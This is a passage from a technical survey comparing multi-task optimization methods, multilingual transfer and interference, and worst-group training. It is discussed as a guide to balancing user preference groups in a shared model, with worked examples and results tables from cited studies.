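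In practice, a group at its achievable optimum still has a small gradient that is mostly noise, and MGDA gives that gradient nearly all the weight. Developers can reduce this problem by rescaling the gradients first. Sener and Koltun's code does this by dividing each gradient by its length and its loss, according to Kurin and colleagues. MGDA then no longer favors a gradient just because it is small, but dividing by length also scales noise up to the size of a real signal, as can happen in GRPO.

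### Fair steps with unequal results

All these methods apply their idea of fairness to the gain from one step, but the final welfare of each task or group can look quite different. Suppose two groups of users share a policy with one adjustable parameter θ, the length of its answers in pages. The first group wants one page and the second wants three, so their losses are (θ − 1)² and (θ − 3)². The model starts near θ = 0, with very short answers.

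At first, both groups gain from longer answers. MGDA stops at θ = 1, where the first group's gradient is zero. The first group's loss is then 0 and the second's is 4. PCGrad and Nash-MTL also end up at about θ = 1, because the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions between one and three pages. Minimizing the plain sum of the losses leads to θ = 2, where each group has a loss of 1. If welfare is the negative of the loss, two pages is also best under both the utilitarian and the maximin aims.

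If the model had started with five-page answers, MGDA would have stopped at three pages, and the second group would have got what it wanted. So the result depends on where training begins. Preference training begins with a model that already has habits, and a group that likes those habits would have an advantage under any rule that requires every group to gain from every step.

More generally, Kurin and colleagues show that MGDA can stop at any point where some choice of weights makes the gradients cancel out, and that Nash-MTL shares these stopping points. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model is better for one task without being worse for another, and the set of all such trade-offs is the Pareto front. Every Pareto optimal model meets the stopping condition, including those that are very good for one group and very bad for another.

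### The case for the weighted sum

The first results for MGDA were strong. Sener and Koltun trained a network to read two overlapping digits. Separate networks read the left digit correctly 97.23% of the time and the right digit 95.90% of the time. A joint network with equal weights scored 96.46% and 94.99%, and none of the fixed weights they tried matched the separate networks. MGDA matched them, with 97.26% and 95.90%. On Cityscapes, it raised segmentation overlap from 54.6% with equal weights to 66.6%.

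Kurin and colleagues suspected that researchers had not tested the weighted sum fairly. They kept all the weights equal and tuned standard protections against overfitting, such as penalizing large parameters and stopping training early. They compared this setup with MGDA, PCGrad and several other methods on overlapping digits, 40 attributes of celebrity faces, and street scenes. They also used reinforcement learning to train simulated robots on 10 and on 50 tasks. No method consistently beat equal weights, but most required more computation. PCGrad took about 35 times as long per epoch on the faces. Training on the 50 robot tasks took about 15 hours with equal weights and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

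They suggest that the special methods helped in earlier studies mainly by limiting overfitting. Without the added protections, equal weights and most of the special methods all quickly drove the training losses on the faces towards their lowest possible values. If conflicting gradients had been the main obstacle, equal weights should have got stuck.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested unequal weights in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* They trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. The results formed a curve of possible trade-offs between the two languages. MGDA, PCGrad, GradNorm and two other methods all gave results on that curve, so a suitable fixed weight could have matched each of them. In most runs, the weights these methods set barely changed during training.

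Computing a separate gradient for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. Xin and colleagues instead used the extra computation to train a model with four times as many layers on a plain weighted sum. This larger model ran slightly faster than MGDA did on the small model and improved the trade-off for both languages.

They also suggest why earlier papers reported gains. Researchers often try only three learning rates, spaced far apart. The choice of those three changed the results six to seven times as much as random variation between repeated runs did. A new method can therefore seem better just because its learning rate happened to suit it.

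In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) trained networks to recognize 345 kinds of object in six styles of image, from photographs to quick drawings. They searched for good weights by training 12 models at once and repeatedly replacing the worst with altered copies of the best. In their smallest network, average accuracy was 46.8% with equal weights, 48.0% with the weights from the search and 42.8% with PCGrad. They caution that methods like PCGrad were not designed for one task in several styles. In a second test, on faces, all the methods were within about 0.1 percentage points of one another.

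Tuning raised accuracy on photographs from 55.6% to 60.4%, but lowered it on infographics, already the lowest of the six styles, from 20.5% to 19.5%. The search had picked weights for their average accuracy, which can rise even when accuracy on the worst-served style falls. If the six styles were preference groups, a developer who cared most about the worst-off group would have to search with a different score.

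Royer and colleagues also measured how often gradients conflicted during training. Conflicts often became more common towards the end, while the loss was still falling steadily, and they did not harm the final model. This makes sense mathematically, because at the minimum of a weighted sum of two losses the weighted gradients cancel out, so unless both are zero they point in exactly opposite directions. A conflict late in training may just mean that the model has reached a point where one task can improve only at the other's expense.

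### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

Minimizing a weighted sum of losses can miss a Pareto-optimal model whatever the weights. Suppose a developer must choose among three models, whose losses for two preference groups are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). All three are Pareto optimal. With a weight of w on the first group and 1 − w on the second, the weighted sums are 1 − w, w and 0.6. One of the first two is always 0.5 or lower, so no choice of w selects the balanced model. Yet the worst-off group has a loss of 0.6 under the balanced model, compared with 1 under either alternative.

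Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, prove that such gaps arise in simple linear networks whose shared layer has fewer units than there are tasks. In their example with three tasks and one shared unit, no weights can reach the balanced trade-off. In an experiment on real data, they also found that specialized methods reached balanced solutions that weighted sums missed. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, any positive weights let every task reach its own optimum, so the gaps depend on tasks competing for limited capacity.

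This result is consistent with the experiments. Xin and colleagues found no method that beat the weighted sum on their translation tasks, and Royer and colleagues acknowledged the limitation but saw it cause no problems in their tests. The limitation may matter more for preference groups that share a policy, because their conflict doesn't shrink as the model grows.

Hu and colleagues suggest randomization as a remedy. In the three-model example, a developer could use each of the two one-sided models for half the answers. Both groups would then have an average loss of 0.5, lower than the balanced model's 0.6. However, each user would get an ideal answer half the time and a very bad one the other half.

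Another option is to replace the sum with a maximum. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, study a rule that minimizes the largest value of

λᵢ(Lᵢ − zᵢ)

where λᵢ is a weight and zᵢ is set at or just below the lowest loss that task i could reach. With suitable weights, this rule can reach every Pareto optimal trade-off. In the three-model example, equal weights and zᵢ = 0 select the balanced model. Lin and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation, which makes training faster.

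If zᵢ is the achievable optimum, Lᵢ − zᵢ is the excess loss. The rule then protects the group furthest from its own best possible result, whereas MGDA protects the group that gains least from the next step. Group A, with its erratic feedback, and group B from the earlier examples have excess losses of 0.05 and 0.40, so training would concentrate on B. If the developer set both zᵢ to zero for lack of a better estimate, training would concentrate on A instead, because its total loss is 0.80 and B's is 0.50.

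### Recent tests and new methods

*AutoScale* includes one of the broadest recent comparisons. It covers a large driving dataset called NuScenes as well as Cityscapes and indoor scenes. The scores again compare joint with separate models, so lower is better:

| Rule | NuScenes | Cityscapes | Indoor scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.14 | 10.62 | 0.97 |
| Best fixed weights from 20 trials | −0.44 | −1.42 | −6.73 |
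| MGDA | 5.57 | 22.88 | 0.11 |
| PCGrad | 4.41 | 10.07 | −1.04 |
| FairGrad | 0.67 | 0.65 | −6.35 |
| AutoScale | −0.37 | −0.03 | −5.67 |

The best fixed weights have the best score on all three datasets. Picking the best of 20 trials may overstate their advantage, but the result supports Xin and colleagues. Equal weights did badly on Cityscapes, which limits what can be concluded from Kurin and colleagues' finding. MGDA's poor score on Cityscapes comes almost entirely from locating object centres, where its error was 17.77, compared with 10.55 for a separate model. Its segmentation was slightly better than a separate model's. One would expect this if the object-centre loss had large gradients and MGDA therefore gave it little weight.

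On indoor scenes, FairGrad's average score was a little worse than that of the best fixed weights, but it came closer to matching or beating a separate model on every task. Its mean error in predicting surface direction was 24.04 degrees, compared with 24.10 for a separate model and 24.42 for the best fixed weights.

*AutoScale* avoids most of the computing time that a search for weights requires, which matters when a single run on NuScenes takes 156 hours. The paper reports that good fixed weights tend to make the tasks' gradients similar in size. Good weights are also associated with a low condition number, a measure that is lowest when the weighted gradients are equally long and at right angles. AutoScale spends the first fifth of training looking for weights with one of these properties, then keeps them fixed for the rest.

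MARIGOLD, a method from Chen and colleagues at Meta, also adjusts the weights throughout training, but it needs less computation and no separate gradient for each task. It makes a small random change to the weights, checks how one real training step would alter each task's loss, and adjusts the weights to improve the worst result. An epoch on indoor scenes took 152 seconds, compared with 375 for MGDA. MARIGOLD's average score there was −4.54 (lower is better), against −4.04 for Nash-MTL and 5.59 for equal weights. On Cityscapes, it scored 8.62, worse than the 5.89 for uncertainty weighting, a much simpler method.

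These tests did not include tuned fixed weights, so they do not address Xin and colleagues' objection. MARIGOLD also shares MGDA's difficulty with a group that cannot improve. The worst result across groups in any step is then at best no change, and giving that group all the weight is enough to achieve that.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues applied these ideas to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The DPO loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than it did at the start of training. They computed a separate DPO loss for each of four goals: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Their method, MGDA-Decoupled, divides each gradient by its loss, finds the weights that make the weighted sum of these scaled gradients shortest, and applies those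 weights to the original gradients.

The improvements were small. An AI judge compared the models' answers with the highest-rated answers in the dataset. With a 2.6-billion-parameter model, MGDA-Decoupled raised the overall margin of wins over losses by 2.3 percentage points, and it was the only method with a statistically significant gain. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the margin rose by 4.7 points, compared with 4.1 for a version that divides each gradient by its length. The comparison included equal weights but not tuned ones. The four goals came from ratings of the same answers, so they probably conflicted less than the preferences of different user groups would.

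Dividing by the loss is meant to favour goals that are still far from their optimum. The ratio of a loss to the length of its gradient roughly estimates that distance, but only if the lowest possible loss is close to zero. Vári-Kakas and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote, but it fails for a group with inconsistent feedback. The DPO loss starts at about 0.69. If only 70% of a group's choices favour the same answer in every pair, no model can bring the group's loss below about 0.61.

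The assumption makes a large difference for groups A and B. The table shows the weights that each rule would give them, again rescaled to add up to 2, if their gradients are at right angles:

| Rule | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| PCGrad | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nash-MTL | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| MGDA | 1.88 | 0.12 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| MGDA-Decoupled, using excess loss instead of loss | 0.40 | 1.60 |

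Group A's loss can fall by only another 0.05, but MGDA-Decoupled gives A about 40 times the weight of group B because A's high loss and small gradient make it look far from its optimum. If the formula used excess loss instead, B would get four times as much weight as A.

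## Multilingual models: when languages help or harm one another

Xin and colleagues treated translation into French and into Chinese as two tasks that compete for one model. The speakers of each language are also a user group, which the model can serve well or badly. Speakers of different languages are the best-studied case of user groups that share a model. Researchers have trained thousands of models to find out which languages gain or lose from sharing, and why.

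### Measuring help and harm

To detect negative transfer, researchers train a second model on one language alone and compare it with the joint model. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, express the difference as a share of the separate model's loss:

(L_separate − L_joint) / L_separate

A negative result means the other languages made the model worse, which multilingual model researchers usually call interference. For example, if the separate model has a loss of 2.0 and the joint model has a loss of 2.1, the result is −0.05.

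Whether languages help or harm one another depends on what the comparison holds equal. If the total amount of training text is fixed, adding a language leaves less text for the others, so the model can get worse at them just because it saw less of them. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, separated this loss of text from the effect of adding English, using models with 1.1 billion parameters. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), raising the English share above about 40% made the model worse at the other languages. When those languages kept 90 billion tokens and English was added on top, English could make up 60% of the data without harming them. The harm in the fixed-total test therefore came from the other languages losing data, not from English itself.

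In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measure how adding a second language changes how fast a model learns a target language. They train one model on the target language alone for 42 billion tokens and record its loss. They then train another on equal parts of the two languages and count the tokens it needs to reach the same loss. If it needs 84 billion, 42 billion of them in the target language, the second language made no difference and the score is 0. The score is 0.5 if the model needs only 63 billion tokens and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

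Model size matters too, because a joint model has fewer parameters per task than separate models of the same size. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained small vision networks on every combination of five tasks. The network trained on all five had a total loss 19% worse than five separate networks of the same size, but 0.3% better than five smaller networks that together needed as much computation as the joint one. A fair test for a user group should therefore compare the shared model with the one the group would otherwise get. If the developer would never pay for a full-size model for that group alone, comparing against one overstates what the group loses by sharing.

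### Why small languages can gain

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, compared seven separate models with one joint model, all trained on Wikipedia. The test was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Language | Separate model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 84.5 | 84.6 |
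| French | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| German | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| Russian | 75.5 | 75.7 |
| Chinese | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| Swahili | 60.1 | 68.7 |
| Urdu | 57.3 | 66.7 |

Wikipedia had so little Swahili and Urdu text that training on it barely helped the separate models for those languages. The joint model also had an advantage in this comparison because it was fine-tuned on task examples in all seven languages. When it was fine-tuned on English examples only, it scored 1.8 to 5.3 points lower than the separate models on the five larger languages, but still slightly higher on Swahili and clearly higher on Urdu.

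A model with too little data tends to overfit, meaning it memorizes its examples instead of learning patterns that also hold for new text. Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020) observed this with Swahili in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*. A model trained only on Swahili was ahead at first, but then its predictions of new text got worse, and a model trained on both Swahili and English overtook it.

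They then simulated a small language by cutting the French data from 16.2 million sentences to 100,000. With all the data, a French model scored 88.0 on a test of finding names in text, and a French–English model scored 86.5. With the reduced data, the French model scored 81.7 and the French–English model scored 83.2. Adding English therefore lowered the French score by 1.5 points when French had all its data, but raised it by 1.5 points when French had little.

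Languages with little data do not always gain from joint training, however. Telugu had about 300,000 sentences and Swahili about 200,000. Training with English raised Swahili's score for finding names from 85.1 to 86.1 but lowered Telugu's from 82.1 to 76.2, and Telugu's scores also fell on the two other tests. Adding Kannada, a related language, raised Telugu's score only to 76.4. Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov suspect that languages compete for parameters, and they found that English gradients conflicted with both French and Arabic gradients early in training.

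Giving each language some layers of its own reduced the harm, raising Telugu's score to 81.2, close to that of the separate model. But the model largely lost the ability to apply what it had learned in one language to another. When it was trained to find names in English and tested in six other languages, its average score fell from 57.4 to 13.8. A more elaborate method trained small language-specific modules to improve the shared layers for all languages. It raised Telugu's score to 79.5 and the average for transfer from English to 61.5, so a model can have language-specific parameters and still transfer well between languages.

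### The curse of multilinguality

As a model of fixed size takes on more languages, each gets a smaller share of its capacity. Conneau and colleagues found that going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially with the small languages, but that adding more after that made the model worse at all of them. They called this the curse of multilinguality. Average accuracy on the sentence test fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100.

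A wider network brought the 30-language model level with the 7-language one. The 100-language model remained behind even with a still wider network. Conneau and colleagues attribute this to its vocabulary, since all the models had the same 150,000 word pieces and 100 languages had to share them. They then built XLM-R, a much larger model for 100 languages, which came within one point of a strong English-only model on a set of English tests.

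Shaham and colleagues studied what causes interference in translation. They paired each of 15 languages with English, using between 156,000 and 52 million sentence pairs per language. In one comparison, Spanish had 15.2 million pairs, a fifth of the data. Networks with 11 million and 44 million parameters showed severe interference. One with 176 million showed none, and one with 704 million translated into Spanish better than a separate English-Spanish model of the same size.

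The number of competing languages made little difference when their combined data stayed at 15.2 million examples, whether it came from one language, four or fourteen. The size of the network relative to the data did matter. When Shaham and colleagues cut all the data to a quarter of its original size, the 44-million-parameter network behaved much like the 176-million-parameter one had with the full data.

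Recent models show the same pattern. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained models that read text as images. Going from 4 to 16 languages lowered the original four languages' scores on all five benchmarks. The data and training computation per language stayed constant, so a loss of data cannot explain the decline. Enlarging the 16-language model from 86 million to 307 million parameters raised those scores above the 4-language model's on every benchmark.

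### Sampling small languages more often

Developers can also change how often training uses each language. The usual method is temperature sampling, which gives a language with n examples a share of the training data proportional to

n^(1/T)

At a temperature T of 1, each language's share of the training samples matches its share of the data. Higher temperatures make the shares more equal. Suppose one language has 1,000,000 sentences and another has 10,000. At T = 5, the larger language is sampled only 100^(1/5) ≈ 2.5 times as often as the smaller one, so the smaller language's share rises from 1% to about 29%.

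The small language still has only 10,000 different sentences. While the model reads the large language's sentences once, it reads each of the small language's sentences about 40 times at T = 5. Longpre and colleagues model the declining value of repetition. In their formula, p passes through the same data are worth as much as

1 + (1 − e^(−λ(p − 1))) / λ

passes through fresh data, where λ measures how quickly repetition loses its value. The last column of the table assumes λ = 0.1 for illustration:

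| Temperature | Small language's share | Passes through its data | Worth in fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 10 | 6.9 |
| 3.3 | 19.9% | 25 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 28.5% | 40 | 10.8 |
| No limit | 50.0% | 100 | 11.0 |

Raising T from 2 to 5 quadruples the repetition but increases its value by only about 50%, while the large language's share falls from 91% to 71%. The formula can also overestimate the value of repetition, because it assumes that extra passes can become useless but not harmful. A model that overfits, as the separate Swahili model did, gets worse with more passes.

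Conneau and colleagues found that a sampling exponent of 0.3 (a temperature of about 3.3) gave the best overall results for 100 languages. Translation researchers often used a temperature of 5. Shaham and colleagues found a trade-off in their two smaller networks, where raising the temperature helped small languages and harmed large ones. In the two larger networks, temperatures of 1 or 2 were often better than 5 for both small and large languages. These networks could learn from the other languages without training on the small ones so often. UniMax, a newer sampling method, limits how many times it repeats a small language's data and otherwise samples languages as evenly as possible.

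### How much larger a joint model must be

Longpre and colleagues measured the cost of adding languages in the largest study of this kind, with 774 training runs and models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the loss on each language to the formula

L = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of data per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The positive exponent on K in the second term means adding languages requires a larger model. The negative exponent on K in the third term means the model needs slightly less data for each language, because it also learns from the others.

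According to this formula, a developer can serve four times as many languages just as well with a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much total data, which is about 32% less data per language. Training takes about 1.4 × 2.74 ≈ 3.8 times as much computation, almost as much as training four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages. The developer saves more computation after training, by running one model of 1.4 times the original size instead of four models.

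Foroutan and colleagues doubt that the number of languages is itself the problem. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always with 40 billion in English, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When those languages appeared in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with 25 and with 400. When they were sampled at a temperature of 3.3, which gives small languages a larger share, it rose from 2.675 to 2.707. They attribute the curse of multilinguality to limited capacity and to sampling methods that repeat noisy text from small languages too often.

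The two studies are compatible. Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share, so each new language took up as much of the training as each old one. In natural proportions, the languages added last are the rarest and hardly change the mixture. Foroutan and colleagues' result therefore shows that a developer can add rare languages while barely harming English, but a stable English loss doesn't show that the model serves the rare languages well. Small models may serve them especially badly. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality*, a 2026 paper, reports that in such models, low-resource languages get none of the benefit they could get from other languages.

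In principle, a model can cover many more languages with little extra capacity. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of a model's internal representations needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would take no more additional capacity than going from 10 to 100. However, the proof only shows that such representations can exist, and training may not find them. The paper also reports a curse in practice, which varied with the data, the computation and the method of evaluation.

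### Choosing which groups to train together

How well a model learns a language can depend as much on which other languages it trains on as on how many. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, trained a model on 50% Chinese, 49.5% Spanish and 0.5% Japanese text, then another with the Spanish and Japanese shares swapped. The models were the same size and trained on the same amount of data, but the one with more Japanese was much better at Chinese. Japanese and Chinese belong to different language families but share many written words.

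Writing systems seem to explain part of the pattern. Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, tested all pairs of 83 languages in small models and found that interference followed script more closely than language family. In Longpre and colleagues' tests with 2-billion-parameter models, pairs with the same script averaged a transfer score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for other pairs. Both averages are negative, so a second language usually slowed learning even at that size. Longpre and colleagues think that a shared script helps because the languages can use the same word pieces. Kesen and colleagues' models have no word pieces, and adding four languages in a familiar script harmed them about as much as adding four in new scripts.

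The benefit of training two languages together is often one-sided. Across all pairs, Longpre and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much language A helped B and how much B helped A. In computer vision, Standley and colleagues found that predicting the direction each surface faces improved the other task in 15 of the 16 two-task networks that included it, but surface prediction itself usually got worse. In their small networks, training it with edge detection improved edge detection by 12.3% and worsened surface prediction by 4.4%. A developer who averages the two changes would train these tasks together, but one who wants no task to get worse would not.

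Standley and colleagues found a way to avoid this choice. They trained networks for every combination of tasks and searched for the set with the lowest total loss for a given amount of computation. One of the best solutions used three networks:

- one for segmentation, depth and surfaces
- one for key points, edges and surfaces
- a smaller one for surfaces alone

The first two networks were trained on surface prediction only to improve their other tasks, and the system used the third network's surface predictions. Other solutions of this kind outperformed five separate full-size networks while using half the computation. A developer could similarly use one user group's data to help train a model for other groups, while serving the first group with its own model.

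Finding the right combinations takes a lot of computation, since 5 groups have 31 possible combinations and 10 groups have 1,023. Tests on small models may not reliably predict which combinations will work in larger ones. Cao and colleagues found that six languages helped one another in nearly the same pattern in models with 50 million and 243 million parameters. But in Standley and colleagues' tests, the effects that pairs of tasks had on each other in a small network were almost uncorrelated with those in a larger one. Tasks that seemed similar, such as predicting depth and surface direction, did not always train well together.

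The best mixture also depends on how much weight each language gets. Cao and colleagues choose the mixture that minimizes a weighted sum of the losses, and suggest basing the weights on how much text exists in each language. That would favour the languages that already have the most data.

### From languages to preferences

Preference groups can gain from sharing a model for the same reason that Swahili did. A separate reward model trained on only a few hundred comparisons from one group will probably overfit, but a joint model can learn from other groups' choices what most people value, such as accuracy and clear writing. Telugu's losses are a reason to compare the joint model with a separate model for each small group instead of assuming that the group gains.

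If a group does worse in the joint model, the developer can test a larger model or collect more of the group's data. In the language studies, a larger model, more data, or both usually reduced the harm. An improvement would suggest that the group's preferences could be satisfied all along and that the model had lacked the capacity or data to learn them.

A translation model's input can specify which language a user wants, but inputs may not identify a user's preference group. Shaham and colleagues put a marker for the target language at the start of each sentence, which makes the translator a policy conditioned on that language. Without the markers, if half the requests to translate "good morning" were for Spanish and half for French, the best possible model would assign each language a probability of one half. This would add log 2 ≈ 0.69 to its average loss per sentence. With four equally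 common languages, the penalty would be log 4 ≈ 1.39.

In Longpre and colleagues' formula, this penalty would belong in L∞, the part of the loss that neither more data nor more capacity reduces. A single policy shared by all groups has the same problem when the groups disagree about the right answer to the same prompt.

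## Noisy groups: why the worst-off group can absorb the training

Noise and missing information can set a floor on a group's loss that training cannot lower. This floor does not affect which model minimizes a fixed-weight average of the groups' losses, but it can affect which model minimizes the loss of whichever group is worst off, because a group with a high floor may stay worst off however well the model serves it.

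### Training for the worst-off group

The standard method of worst-group training is Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, worked out how to use it with large neural networks. If L₁ to Lₘ are the average losses of m groups, the method looks for the model that minimizes

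max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ)

Minimizing the worst-off group's loss applies the maximin aim to losses instead of welfare. It also protects against changes in who uses the model, because no mixture of the groups can have a higher average loss than the worst-off group.

The program does not simply train on the worst group at each step, which can make training unstable. It gives every group a weight, equal at first, and regularly multiplies each weight by

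exp(η × the group's current loss)

It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and the model trains on the weighted losses. The step size η controls how quickly the weights change. This adds less than 5% to the training time.

The multiplications compound. Suppose group A, whose feedback is erratic, stays at a loss of 0.80, group B stays at 0.50, and η is 0.1. After 100 updates, A has about 20 times the weight of B, and after 200, about 400 times.

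Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on tasks where a misleading clue works for most of the training examples. In 4,795 composite photographs of birds, waterbirds usually appeared against water, and only 56 pictures showed a waterbird on land. In 162,770 photographs of celebrities, blond hair usually meant a woman, and only 1,387 pictures showed blond men. The third task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signalled a contradiction, but not always. The table shows the test accuracy for the worst group, in per cent:

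| Training | Birds | Hair colour | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, standard settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Average loss, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

Under standard settings, Group DRO made little difference on two of the three tasks. The networks were large enough to fit almost every training example, so every group's training loss was close to zero and there was no worst group to favour. The errors appeared only on new examples. Stopping training early kept the networks from fitting every training example, and the choice of objective then determined which examples they got right. A strong penalty on large parameters had a similar effect on the two image tasks. With early stopping, Group DRO's average accuracy was at most 3 percentage points below that of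 ordinary training.

Sagawa and colleagues also tried sampling every group equally often. With the best settings for each method, equal sampling came close to Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on birds (88.0% against 91.4%) and hair colour (83.3% against 88.9%). On sentence pairs it reached only 64.8%, below the 66.4% of ordinary training and far below Group DRO's 77.7%. Equal sampling does not adjust for some groups being harder to fit than others.

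In all three tasks, the worst group could improve a great deal. Group DRO is more likely to fail when the worst group's labels are noisy, and the settings that make it effective also expose it to this problem. A network that memorizes its training data can drive even a noisy group's training loss to zero. Early stopping prevents memorization, so the noisy group's loss stays high and its weight keeps growing. Developers usually fine-tune language models for only a few passes through the data, so preference training may well resemble training with early stopping.

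### How noise changes the choice

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) demonstrates the problem with two groups and a model that must predict the same number for both. The first group's true value is always 0.1. The second group's is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The loss is squared error, and the model can predict only 0.3 or 0.6.

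For the first group, the losses are (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04 and (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25. For the coin group, they are

½ × 0.3² + ½ × 0.7² = 0.29

½ × 0.6² + ½ × 0.4² = 0.26

The ideal answer for the coin group would be 0.5, and even that would have a loss of 0.25, because nobody can predict the coin. The table also shows each group's excess loss compared with the better of the two available answers:

| Answer | Loss, steady group | Loss, coin group | Excess loss, steady group | Excess loss, coin group |
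|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Worst-group training picks 0.6 because its highest group loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. Choosing 0.6 over 0.3 lowers the coin group's loss by 0.03 but raises the steady group's by 0.21. Minimizing the highest excess loss picks 0.3. It would also do so if the developer measured excess loss from the lowest conceivable losses, which are 0 for the steady group and 0.25 for the coin group. Both groups would then have an excess loss of 0.04 under 0.3, while under 0.6 the steady group would have 0.25 and the coin group 0.01.

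Leximin, applied to the raw losses, would also pick 0.6, since the worst losses are not tied.

The effect is stronger if the model can give any number x. Suppose that the second group's values average 0.5 and vary around that average with variance v. The group's loss is then (x − 0.5)² + v. Without noise, worst-group training picks 0.3, halfway between the two groups. With a little noise, it picks the point where the two losses are equal:

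x = 0.3 + 1.25v

The answer therefore moves towards the noisy group's ideal of 0.5 as v grows. It reaches 0.5 when v is 0.16, the square of the distance between 0.1 and 0.5, and stays there for any larger v. The steady group then has no influence. The coin's variance of 0.25 is well above 0.16. Minimizing the highest excess loss instead gives 0.3 at every level of noise.

Worst-group training can give a preference group more influence over a shared answer just because its members' feedback is inconsistent. The method treats the unavoidable part of the loss as if the model could reduce it, so more noise can outweigh a better argument for compromise.

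Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, find the same structure in linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. A group's loss is its noise variance plus the squared distance between the model's weights and the group's ideal weights, measured on a scale that depends on the group's inputs. If one group's noise is large enough, Group DRO may minimize that group's loss alone. Subtracting each group's lowest possible loss removes the noise variance and leaves only the squared distance.

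### Subtracting the achievable optimum

Agarwal and Zhang call their alternative minimax regret optimization. It minimizes

max(L₁ − L₁\*, L₂ − L₂\*, …, Lₘ − Lₘ\*)

where L₁\* to Lₘ\* are the groups' achievable optima. The weights can follow the same rule as in Group DRO, with each group's excess loss in place of its loss. If the excess losses of groups A and B stay at 0.05 and 0.40, B has 33 times the weight of A after 100 updates, whereas Group DRO would give A 20 times the weight of B.

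The same subtraction would change nothing in an average, as Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, point out. With fixed weights p₁ and p₂,

p₁(L₁ − L₁\*) + p₂(L₂ − L₂\*) = (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂) − (p₁L₁\* + p₂L₂\*)

The last bracket is constant with respect to the model's parameters, so both versions have the same gradient and the same best model. In a weighted sum, excess loss matters only if it sets the weights, as in He and colleagues' method. In a maximum, subtracting a different constant from each group's loss can change which group has the highest value and therefore determines what the model learns.

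Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which excess loss arguably leads to the worse choice. A developer has three models to choose from. The first group's loss under the third model is slightly above 0.50, here 0.51:

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Highest loss | Highest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

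The lowest achievable loss is 0 for group 1 and 0.40 for group 2. Minimizing the highest excess loss picks the second model, which lowers group 1's loss by just 0.01 compared with the third model but raises group 2's by 0.50. Worst-group training picks the third model, which seems better.

Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this can happen when the groups' best models differ greatly, perhaps because of overfitting. Group 1's optimum of 0 comes from a model that is useless to group 2. If that model had memorized group 1's examples, 0 would be too strict a standard. With a more realistic optimum of 0.45, group 1's excess losses under the second and third models would be 0.05 and 0.06, and the rule would pick the third model.

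Even with accurate optima, any rule that minimizes a maximum can raise one group's loss a lot to lower another's slightly. Worst-group training did this in the coin example, and excess loss did it here. Minimizing the sum of the losses selects the better choice both times (0.33 against 0.51 for the coin, and 0.91 for the third model against 1.00 and 1.40 for the others). Excess loss removes the advantage a group gets from noise, but the developer still has to decide how much priority to give the worst-off group.

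### A test with deliberately noisy labels

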